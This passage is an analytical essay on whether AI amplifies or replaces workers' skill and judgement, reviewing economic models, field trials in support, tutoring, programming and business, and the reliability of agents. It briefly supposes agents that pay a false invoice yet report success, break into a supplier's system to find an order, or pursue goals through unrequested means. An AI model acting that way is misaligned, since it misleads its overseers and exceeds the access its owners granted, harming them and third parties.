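Here e is the worker's effort, s is her implementation skill and θ is the quality of the tool. The function p gives the probability that she carries out the improvement successfully, and c is her cost of effort. A success is worth Δ if she knows how to use it, and her payoff judgement, α, is the probability that she does. By definition, a better tool raises p or lowers c at any level of effort, and makes extra effort less worthwhile.

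Agrawal and colleagues prove that a worker with a better tool puts in less effort and produces more value. The gain is larger for people with better opportunity judgement, since they have more chances to use the tool. If the tool is also assumed to replace skill, the gain is smaller for people with more implementation skill.

The result for payoff judgement is less clear. In the authors' example, an AI diagnostic tool that raises the accuracy of diagnoses from 70% to 90% is worth three times as much to a doctor who knows how to treat 90% of her patients as to one who can treat only 30%. But this holds only if accuracy does rise, and the doctor may take less care herself once she has the tool. The model does not determine in general whether the better tool or the reduced care has the larger effect. With one convenient choice of formulas the two cancel exactly, and success is no more likely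 with an excellent tool than with a poor one. The authors rightly warn against taking this special case literally, but it shows that a company can buy a more accurate system and get no more accurate results, even if everyone behaves rationally.

### When a tool narrows or widens the gap

To study pay, the paper uses that convenient choice, in which p is the square root of se + θ and c is simply e. Leaving out discounting, a worker's expected output is then

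V = Γ(α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s), where Γ = γ/(1 − γ).

The first term in the brackets is what she would gain from each chance without the tool, and it rises with her skill. The second is what the tool adds, and it falls with her skill, so a worker with s = 0.5 gets twice the boost of a worker with s = 1. Opportunity judgement, through Γ, multiplies both terms. If workers differ mainly in skill, a modest tool narrows the gap between them. As the tool improves, differences in judgement matter more and the gap widens again, so it follows a U-shaped curve. If workers differ mainly in opportunity judgement, the gap widens from the start.

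The paper also claims that the curve is U-shaped when workers differ only in skill. This appears to be a mistake. Beyond a certain tool quality, the formula makes the less skilled worker's effort negative, and the gap widens only after that point. If effort stops at zero instead, each chance is worth αΔ√θ whatever the worker's skill, and the gap between two workers with equal judgement closes permanently. Any later widening must come from differences in judgement, which fits the paper's main argument better than its special case does.

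The model could explain conflicting evidence about who benefits most from AI. In a call centre, AI raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled staff by 34% and made little difference to experienced staff. In a university debating competition, AI made the stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and hardly helped the weaker ones. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the call-centre tool replaced prediction, while the debaters needed judgement to pick out the AI's good suggestions. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and neither study measured judgement separately from skill.

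Microsoft's Kinect is an older and more direct example of the shift. When it gave researchers a ready-made machine-vision system, specialists in machine vision published less, and generalists who could see new uses for it gained. Agrawal and colleagues similarly expect that as tools even out implementation skills within teams, control will tend to pass to whoever has the better judgement, as it passed from typesetters to editors with desktop publishing. The time and effort colleagues spend communicating can slow or reverse this change.

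### Why the model favours people with tools over automation

In the same paper, an automated system differs from a tool because somebody has to specify its judgement in advance. By assumption, this judgement is at best as good as a person's on the day, and usually worse. If a person finds the next improvement 80% of the time and an automated system is 90% as good, the system finds it 72% of the time. The expected total gain then falls from 4M to about 2.6M, where M is the gain from each improvement. To make up the difference, the system would have to gain about 56% more from each improvement, through better work or lower costs.

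Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may lead to less automation, because they make people's flexible judgement more productive. They note that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate telephone switching. However, their conclusion depends on the tool improving while the automated system stays the same. With AI, the same model often powers both, so a new version that helps workers more may also be able to do more of the work without them.

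The comparison also leaves out scale, which is explicitly outside the paper's model of a single worker. This is a large omission, since the appeal of digital leverage is that a program can run in any number of copies. A company might accept 64% of the value on each task if it could do a thousand times as many tasks.

### AI that assists and AI that works alone

A second model centres on scale. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) begins with an organisation in which "workers" take on problems and "solvers" help when workers get stuck. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems she can solve alone. Each question takes up a fraction h of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers get stuck on a share 1 − z of problems, so one solver can support n = 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. With h = 0.5, one solver can support four workers who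 can each solve half of their problems, or ten who can each solve 80%. The most knowledgeable people become solvers because their knowledge can then be used on many problems instead of one.

Ide and Talamàs model AI as adding a large supply of agents that all have the same knowledge. They compare autonomous AI, which can do the job of a worker or a solver, with non-autonomous AI, which can only answer people's questions. In both cases they assume there are more AI agents than people can work with.

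The table shows what their formulas imply when each solved problem is worth $100, h is 0.5, people's knowledge ranges evenly from none to complete, and AI can solve 85% of problems.

| Person's pay | No AI | AI only assists | AI can work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve nothing alone | $36 | $85 | $43 |
| Can solve 85%, like the AI | $100 | $91 | $85 |
| Can solve everything | $158 | $124 | $200 |
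| Average of all people | $69 | $87 | $71 |

AI that only assists people benefits the least knowledgeable most. Spare AI agents would otherwise be idle, so their advice is free, and someone who knows nothing can solve 85% of her problems and keep the proceeds. Experts lose because AI answers many of the questions people used to bring them.

When AI can work alone, its time is no longer free, because each agent could earn $85 by itself. The person who knows nothing pays $42.50 for half an agent's time, which halves her income. The expert earns $200 by supporting about 13 AI agents and solving the 15% of problems they can't.

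Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only assists, because agents that would have been idle solve problems themselves. They describe this as a trade-off between output and inequality. In the example, average pay is also $16 lower with autonomous AI, so the owners of the computers receive all the extra output and some of what people would otherwise have earned. A law that let AI advise but never act would move the economy from the last column of the table towards the one before it. Its supporters might want it for safety, but it would also redistribute a good deal of income.

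If autonomous AI is less capable and can solve only 42.5% of problems, pay for the least knowledgeable person falls from $36 to $27, because AI competes with her for routine work and the best solvers stop helping her and support AI agents instead. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where researchers found that junior analysts were losing contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that had brought them together.

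AI that knows little moves some people from routine work into problem-solving, while AI that knows a lot moves some problem-solvers back into routine work. For human oversight, it matters how many people can still solve problems that the AI cannot. About 30% of people spend their time on such problems with the weaker AI, and about 5% do with the stronger AI. Those few are very well paid, but even they lose if AI can solve everything. In a further version of the model, AI agents outnumber the problems worth working on, and everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work.

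All of this assumes that an agent can tell when it has failed. In the model, a stuck worker asks for help, so every hard problem reaches somebody who may be able to solve it. A real agent may pay a false invoice and report success. Someone then has to look for the mistake, at a cost the model leaves out.

### Stethoscopes and autopilots

AI that only assists people is different from AI that amplifies them. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the assistant supplies answers to people who lack them. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Autor and the Google executive Manyika, recommends a different kind of help, which it calls collaboration. Its examples of collaboration tools include the stethoscope and the chain saw, which are useful only to people who already have the expertise to use them. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, need no expertise from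 the user.

Automation tools need to be more reliable than collaboration tools. Nobody would accept a lift that regularly stuck between floors, but a stethoscope can be useful even if it misses a great deal, because the doctor is still examining the patient. Autor and Manyika argue that it is a mistake for a company to try to automate a task and, if the system falls short, keep a person beside it as a safeguard, because a failed automation tool works badly as a collaboration tool.

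Their main example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009 the aircraft's speed sensors froze, and the autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended. The pilots, who had little recent practice in flying by hand, suddenly had to take control while facing at least 19 warning and caution messages. The aircraft was still what the historian David Mindell calls "a perfectly good airplane", but they put it into a stall and never recovered. The autopilot had removed the need for their expertise on ordinary flights, but they had to rely on it in an emergency.

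A head-up display, by contrast, projects speed, pitch and direction onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who does the flying. If it fails during a landing, her hands are already on the controls. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when an automatic system lands the plane. The equivalent for an invoice agent would be a screen that shows the order, the delivery note and the supplier's payment history side by side while a clerk decides. That would keep the clerk's skills fresh but bring back much of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

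AI can work in either way, even within a single product. An experienced lawyer may argue with a chatbot's draft, while a novice may simply copy it. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes an argument by Autor and two colleagues that AI will more often be better at collaboration, because it does not follow fixed rules and is therefore harder to trust on its own. This is a good argument about unreliable AI, but it weakens as reliability improves. Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI would probably not be ready to replace experts outright for most of the next decade. That forecast looks less safe, at least in software, now that agents can finish a day's programming unaided.

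Companies may not choose collaboration even where it works better. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, blame misaligned incentives, habits that are hard to reverse and an ideology that favours automation. The choice may already be affecting jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a finding that employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and has held steady or grown where AI complements judgement. Gans also thinks AI amplifies people but does not accept the policy argument. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he says that after reading Acemoglu and his colleagues he still does not know what "pro-worker AI" means. His objection is reasonable, since the same assistant may raise a novice worker's pay and lower an expert's.

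### If judgement does not stay with people

The finding that AI amplifies human judgement depends on the assumption that judgement stays with people. In the main model of Agrawal and colleagues, a better tool leaves opportunity judgement unchanged, though they note that a tool could improve it. They also assume that an automated system never has better judgement than the person it would replace. These assumptions suit a spreadsheet well, but are less suited to AI if, as some evidence suggests, AI can supply judgement too. Even Autor and Manyika call AI the first machine that can make high-stakes, one-off expert decisions at scale.

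The value each of the two workers adds to AI depends on how many chances they spot that it misses. Suppose that AI can spot 70% of ten chances and act on them without help, producing $700 a week. If the workers' misses are independent of AI's, pairing AI with the stronger worker adds $240 a week, and pairing it with the weaker one adds $120. If AI spots 95% of the chances, these gains fall to $40 and $20. If the workers spot only chances that AI spots too, they add nothing. So a person can be worth employing alongside AI with better judgement than hers, but only if she spots some chances it misses and her wage is less than the value they add.

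A newer model, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), drops the assumption that people must direct the work and lets copies of an AI form their own firms. Its example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing but help others work together. Coordination resembles the directing role that people are supposed to keep, though it is not quite the same as judgement. It also limits how large a firm can usefully grow. If y is the average ability to coordinate, the best size is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, which is 6 members at y = 0.75 and about 57 at y = 0.97, with no limit above y = 1.

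In Imas and colleagues' model, when AI becomes superhuman at coding and writing but still coordinates poorly, human coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39 in the model's units). But both earn far less than they did without AI, when coordinators earned 2.41 and specialists 4.15, so AI amplifies the coordinators' pay only relative to the specialists'. Once AI passes the coordination threshold, larger AI firms are always more productive, and some coordinators lose their jobs. If AI is superhuman at the other tasks as well, both coordinators are out of work, while the specialists still find some in a small niche market. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios and not forecasts, and they consider today's AI fairly poor at coordination. But because coordinators lose their jobs first in the model, it reverses the usual advice to move from doing the work to directing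 it.

These models treat judgement as an ability that one party can have more of than another. That works for opportunity judgement, because a company can count the improvements that a person or an AI system finds. Payoff judgement also involves deciding whose interests matter. An AI system may predict better than the company's owner which suppliers will go bankrupt if she pays them late, but a better prediction does not determine whether she should give up some of her profit to save them.

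## Whether AI amplifies the people who use it

The models of Agrawal and colleagues and of Ide and Talamàs show who would gain from AI under particular assumptions, and trials can show who actually gains. If AI multiplies skill, skilled users should gain most, and if it substitutes for skill, less skilled users should. If it works alone, the user's skill should matter little.

For example, an agent that pays 2,000 invoices a day does so whichever clerk switches it on. Multiplication is harder to detect because it can widen the gap in output between workers while leaving the ratio unchanged, as in the earlier example of two workers with the same tool. Researchers who report only percentages may therefore miss it. They also tend to measure skill by past performance, which mixes speed with judgement about what to do.

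### Customer support

The call-centre result mentioned earlier, in which novices gained most and experienced staff little, comes from the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They studied a company that introduced an AI assistant for customer-support staff in stages, which let them compare staff who had it with staff still waiting for it. Those who had it resolved about 14% more issues an hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on software products, puts the number of staff at 5,179 and adds that customers were more satisfied and fewer staff left. The assistant seems to have substituted for skill by passing on the habits of the best staff. It gave new employees on their first day what colleagues had taken months to learn, but gave those colleagues advice they already followed.

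A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), partly supports this. AI assistance improved the conversations between staff and customers but not how well staff resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the routines of the top performers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had studied technical support for businesses, where conversations are long and a good suggestion can fix the fault. In ordinary customer service, whether someone gets a refund may depend more on company policy than on what the staff member writes.

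The same pattern appeared when AI helped people tutor children. Stanford researchers tested Tutor CoPilot, which guides human tutors during live maths sessions. *What Happens When an AI Assistant Helps the Tutor* (Langreo, 2024) describes the study as the first randomised trial of its kind. The tool raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes that the least experienced tutors gained most.

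### Business advice and lesson plans

AI advice had a very different effect on small businesses in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random selection of 640 entrepreneurs a business assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the assistant, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

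Otis and colleagues found that the better entrepreneurs differed from the others in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Their questions were no better, and the advice they received was no different. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, the assistant supplied options, but users still had to exercise judgement.

This result comes from only part of the sample, which makes it less certain, and it would deserve little weight on its own. However, a trial in Turkey found something similar among teachers. According to The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers at a chain of private schools an assistant based on ChatGPT. Over ten weeks, the teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students' average scores did not change, but scores fell among students whose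 teachers had gotten weaker results before the trial. The lead author, Alp Sungu, suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI writes and weaker ones hand it out as it is. This is a guess, because the researchers did not observe any lessons. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools.

Neither result is multiplication in the strict sense, because a tool that multiplied everyone's output would not make anyone worse off. AI advice seems to help only people who can recognise and discard the bad parts. If so, the leverage metaphor is slightly misleading for this kind of work, since the same tool can make people's work better or worse.

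### Experienced programmers, in 2025 and since

It is less clear whether AI amplifies programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

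METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on speed.

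The tools had improved, and many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. But the people and tasks in the trial had also changed, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

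METR concludes that its new estimate is probably too low and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds speed-ups of roughly 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Its author chose values at the high end to see how much selection might matter.

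Survey estimates are much larger. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026. But METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The survey and the trial covered different groups, so the survey answers could still be right, but the conflict is a good reason to trust them less. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents' median estimate of the increase in speed was threefold, well above their estimates of the increase in value.

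METR recruited only experienced developers, so its trials cannot show whether novices gain more. The first trial does show that skill alone was not enough to benefit from the AI of early 2025, at least for developers who already knew their code well.

### Three trials of AI tutors

An AI tutor is supposed to improve what students can do without it, and this aim can conflict with increasing their output while they use it. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it. Students whose version only gave guidance did not do worse.

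Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching and produced three different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers maths lessons in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low studied remedial maths in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' results are. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

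| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in 12 secondary schools | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates, with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Place of the AI | Half of all maths lessons, which teachers planned around it | A chat window beside daily practice exercises | An optional assistant on the course website |
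| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | The median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in tests | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in tests | −0.37 SD in grades, among sections of the same course |

Much of the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee probably comes from how the AI fit into the lesson. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objective and wrote the opening questions. Students then worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class discussed the results. In Tennessee, the AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away from each exercise. Almost every pupil tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the chat window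 to open by itself, but pupils wrote to the tutor no more than before.

The Tennessee gains were about as large as those from the same practice exercises without AI, so the exercises may account for all of the improvement. The program cost only about $15 per pupil per year. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology already works as a tutor for students who are keen to learn from it, but most students do not use it that way.

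Poor teaching by the AI is a less likely explanation. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors who prepared students for the GRE, an American admissions test, and found equivalent gains. Those students had joined a study to be tutored, whereas a 12-year-old in remedial maths has not asked for a tutor. More use does not guarantee more learning. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports a Stanford research review which found that human supervision increased students' use of AI tutors but not their achievement.

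The alternatives to the AI also differed from place to place. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, so a lesson with Gemini may have replaced a fairly weak lesson. Most of the comparison classes in Tennessee already used other maths software. Maryland's students had lecturers, office hours and classmates to turn to.

The Maryland result is the hardest to explain, because few students used the assistant. If the 15% who did accounted for the whole loss, each would have had to lose about 2.5 SD, or 28 points out of 100, which is not believable. Any real effect must therefore have reached students who never used it. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering an official assistant may have led students to think AI was acceptable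 in general and turn to other chatbots. Students with access were also less active on the course website and seem to have gone to office hours less. But there were only 30 instructors, so differences in their teaching and marking could explain some of the difference in grades. Across all courses, the estimated loss was smaller, at 0.29 SD, and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

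Those who did use the assistant mostly wanted answers. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the study, 73.8% of the 3,460 requests were for answers, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. In Sierra Leone, only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. Guidance from instructors may be the deciding factor. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 7,200 students, students learned more when instructors designed AI tools for their own courses.

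The Sierra Leone results fit multiplication, since stronger students gained more. A student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside organisation to set and score the tests. Google suspects that weaker readers and students with little experience of computers had trouble using the tool. In Tennessee, the effect did not clearly vary with pupils' earlier scores. That looks like the third prediction, in which the user's skill matters little, but the result would be the same if pupils mostly ignored the tutor.

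### Succeeding often and succeeding reliably

The Princeton finding that agents' reliability lags behind their accuracy comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026), which Narayanan's team later revised to cover 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers borrow four questions from aviation and nuclear engineering. Does the agent behave the same way each time? Does it cope with small changes in its instructions or surroundings? Can it tell when it is likely to fail? How much damage does it do when it fails?

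To answer the first question, they ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. Of the two 70% accurate agents described earlier, the one that always succeeds at the same tasks scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The one that may fail at any task scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16.

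The researchers used two sets of tasks: GAIA, which has 165 questions that require searching the web and working with files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. All the models had modest consistency at best, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. For example, an agent that processes invoices might recover from a database crash but make mistakes when told to "settle this invoice" instead of "pay this bill".

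Newer models give better estimates of how often they will be right. But if an agent reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence scores match its average accuracy perfectly without helping anyone find its mistakes. Newer models got better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest got worse. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which suggests that agents may also make mistakes when paying invoices.

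Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, and they kept only 26 tasks from τ-bench because others contained errors. They also tried only one way of connecting each model to its tools on each set. The strongest agents of December 2026 are newer than any they tested, so the gap may have narrowed, but two years of rapid progress in accuracy did not close it.

### The price of a check

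An unreliable agent costs its user time even when it succeeds, because the user does not know that it has succeeded. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With an agent, the user spends d minutes giving instructions and v minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

d + v + (1 − p)H.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 5 minutes to explain to an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and the user redoes the task by hand when the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, the expected total is 31 minutes, about half the time by hand. If checking takes 40 minutes, as it might for a contract or complicated code, the total is 51 minutes and the agent saves only 9. Raising its success rate to 99% saves only about 5 minutes more, because the user still checks everything.

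Suppose the agent still succeeds only 90% of the time but can flag a fifth of its work as doubtful, and that fifth contains all its failures. The user checks only that fifth, and the average time falls to 19 minutes. In this example, knowing where the mistakes are saves far more time than making fewer of them. That ability has improved least consistently in the Princeton tests.

The formula could also explain why experienced developers were slower with AI in early 2025. An expert who can do the same task by hand in 30 minutes, but needs 25 minutes to check unfamiliar code, spends 33 minutes with the agent. A novice who needs 90 minutes by hand saves a lot of time even with 40 minutes of checking. AI substitutes for skill in this example because the expert has less time to save. However, the formula assumes that every check catches every mistake, so it overstates the benefit to novices, who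 are more likely to accept bad work.

### AI in ordinary companies

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of AI agents in ordinary companies, so the evidence on their effects in those companies is much weaker. The largest source is probably Faros AI, a vendor that tracks engineering work and had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by May 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that individual developers in these teams kept their gains in output. But time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output did. We would expect this if AI made code take little effort to write but it still took a lot to check.

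The figures have no randomised comparison group, and teams that adopt AI heavily may also be in a hurry. The review also warrants some caution because it describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged in METR's follow-up, when that estimate went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving.

AI companies report much larger gains. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies more than twice the research output per person. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, Anthropic's staff build the models they use and can change their procedures to suit those models, so an insurance company, for example, should not expect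 the same gains.

Outside software, the broadest figures are older and show smaller gains. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that in a 2024 study of eleven Danish occupations, people said chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working hours. Those chatbots answered questions but did not carry out tasks, so an agent could save much more time, though it could also leave people much more work to check.

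### Which prediction fits which work

AI substitutes for skill where experienced colleagues already know a good answer. Customer support is the clearest case, and live tutoring by novices is another. A company that gives staff in these jobs an AI assistant should expect the weakest to improve and the best to perform about as well as before.

For open-ended work, in which the user must choose among suggestions, prior ability seems to matter more with AI than without it. The Kenyan and Turkish trials support this, as does the trial in Sierra Leone, although learning maths is different from running a shop. This evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing groups within each trial. Still, it best supports the view that AI amplifies judgement, and it suggests that AI can make poor judgement more harmful.

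It is not settled whether AI amplifies programmers. Using it probably slowed experienced developers down in early 2025 and probably saves them some time now, with the amount depending on how long their code takes to check. The same agent could easily save time on a startup's throwaway prototype and lose time on a bank's payment system, even if the engineers are equally good.

None of these trials confirms the prediction that the user's skill will stop mattering. The fixed script that pays routine invoices comes close, since it runs identically for everyone, but people had to decide its rules first. To test this prediction with an agent, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same goals, let the agent finish unattended, and have someone else judge the results. If the experts' results were no better, the agent would have replaced their skill. If they were better, it would matter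 whether the experts had set better goals or noticed more of the agent's mistakes. A company could write down good goals once and reuse them, but it would still need someone to notice the mistakes.

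## The case that AI is new in kind

Someone can accept that AI amplifies good judgement in a shop or a classroom and still think that experience with earlier technology is a poor guide to it. The argument that AI is a new kind of technology usually relies on five features: its behaviour comes from training, it pursues goals over long tasks, it can supply judgement, it can depart from its instructions, and it speeds up its own development. Each seems to have a precedent in some older technology, and comparing the two shows how much of the feature is new.

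### What the advocates claim

The 2026 blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about how slowly AI will spread, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting AI and reveals little about AI itself. Earlier tools complemented human thought, whereas AI emulates thought and can act on the result.

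The post also objects to reasoning from past false alarms. People have often wrongly predicted a break with the past, but if that record settled the matter, no change could ever be bigger than the ones before it. The Roman poet Lucretius described a man who thinks a small river is huge because he has never seen a larger one. The objection is fair, but it shows only that a very large change is possible, and advocates still need evidence that AI is one.

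Part of the case that AI is new in kind comes from a lecture that Clark (2026) gave to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok and printed in *Import AI 477*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers that the "singularity" had begun. He took the word from the writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in 1993 for a point at which machines drive progress so fast that people have to discard their existing models of the world. Clark's forecast is more modest than the word suggests. For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has discovered less. He expects AI to reverse this, and sees the first signs in mathematics, biology and robotics. He began the lecture by saying that he is a human being, that there is one of him, and that it took him almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. By contrast,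 a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for.

The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, written by the blogger Scott Alexander, came before either of these and identifies recursive self-improvement as the biggest disagreement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* acknowledges substantial overlap with that reply but adds the risk of biological weapons. It calls this the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI would only have to lower the skill a person needs to make a dangerous pathogen. But AI could pose this risk without being new in kind. It would be multiplying the work of someone with a terrible goal, which fits the leverage view quite well.

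### Behaviour that comes from training

Clark has called AI "more akin to something grown than something made", in an essay quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). If a company uses a script to pay invoices, anyone who reads code can find the line that allows a 2% difference from the order. An AI agent has no such line, because its behaviour comes from training. The company can tell the agent to allow 2%, but it has to test the agent to find out whether it will follow that instruction.

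Trials can miss rare errors. If an agent handles n test invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 invoices without a mistake, the error rate could therefore still be one in 1,000, which means 40 mistakes a day at 40,000 invoices a day. To match the clerk's daily number of mistakes, the agent would need an error rate of one in 100,000, and the company would need about 300,000 test invoices without a mistake to support that rate. Those test invoices would also have to resemble the ones that arrive next year.

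Medicine has long had this problem. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. Doctors relied on experience and later on trials, and regulators now also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Animal breeders have a similar problem. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred foxes only for tameness but also got foxes with floppy ears and curly tails.

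So people can manage things whose behaviour they cannot specify, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably treat this difference as a reason to test AI the way we test drugs. But test results stay valid for longer for a drug than for an AI model. Aspirin remains the same molecule, while companies replace their AI models every few months, and the Princeton tests found that rewording an instruction was enough to make many agents do worse. By the end of a ten-year trial, nobody would still be using the model it tested. AI is easier to test in one way, though, because a developer can run the same model on the same case a thousand times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

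### Goals that take hours or days

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard measure of how long a task an AI agent can manage in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on a set of tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could do programming tasks that take people about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every five months.

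Much of the gap between this figure and the half-hour tasks in the International AI Safety Report could come from the success rate each uses. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in any hour of work and completes half of 12-hour tasks. It would complete about 97% of half-hour tasks, but a 99% success rate would require tasks of about ten minutes or less.

Machines have long worked towards goals without anyone approving each step. An autopilot can hold an aircraft's course and height for ten hours, correcting for the wind. Trading programs act far faster than people can follow, so they can do great damage before anyone reacts. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

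An autopilot, however, has almost no choice in how it does its task. It moves a few control surfaces to reach the settings a pilot entered, and its engineers can list everything it can do. A trading program can place an order or cancel one. An AI agent with a browser and an email account can do most of what a person can do at a computer, and it chooses the intermediate steps itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of someone who wants a coffee delivered and whose AI starts a coffee business to supply it. An invoice agent that cannot find an order number might search the company's old emails, as its owner would hope, or it might get into the supplier's system and look there.

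A company can remove most of this freedom. An agent that may only approve or hold an invoice is much like a trading program, and engineers could test it in similar ways. But then a clerk has to do the searching and write to the suppliers, so the company loses much of what it was paying for. The new feature is the agent's open-ended choice of means, which people grant because it is useful.

### A near tie with professional forecasters

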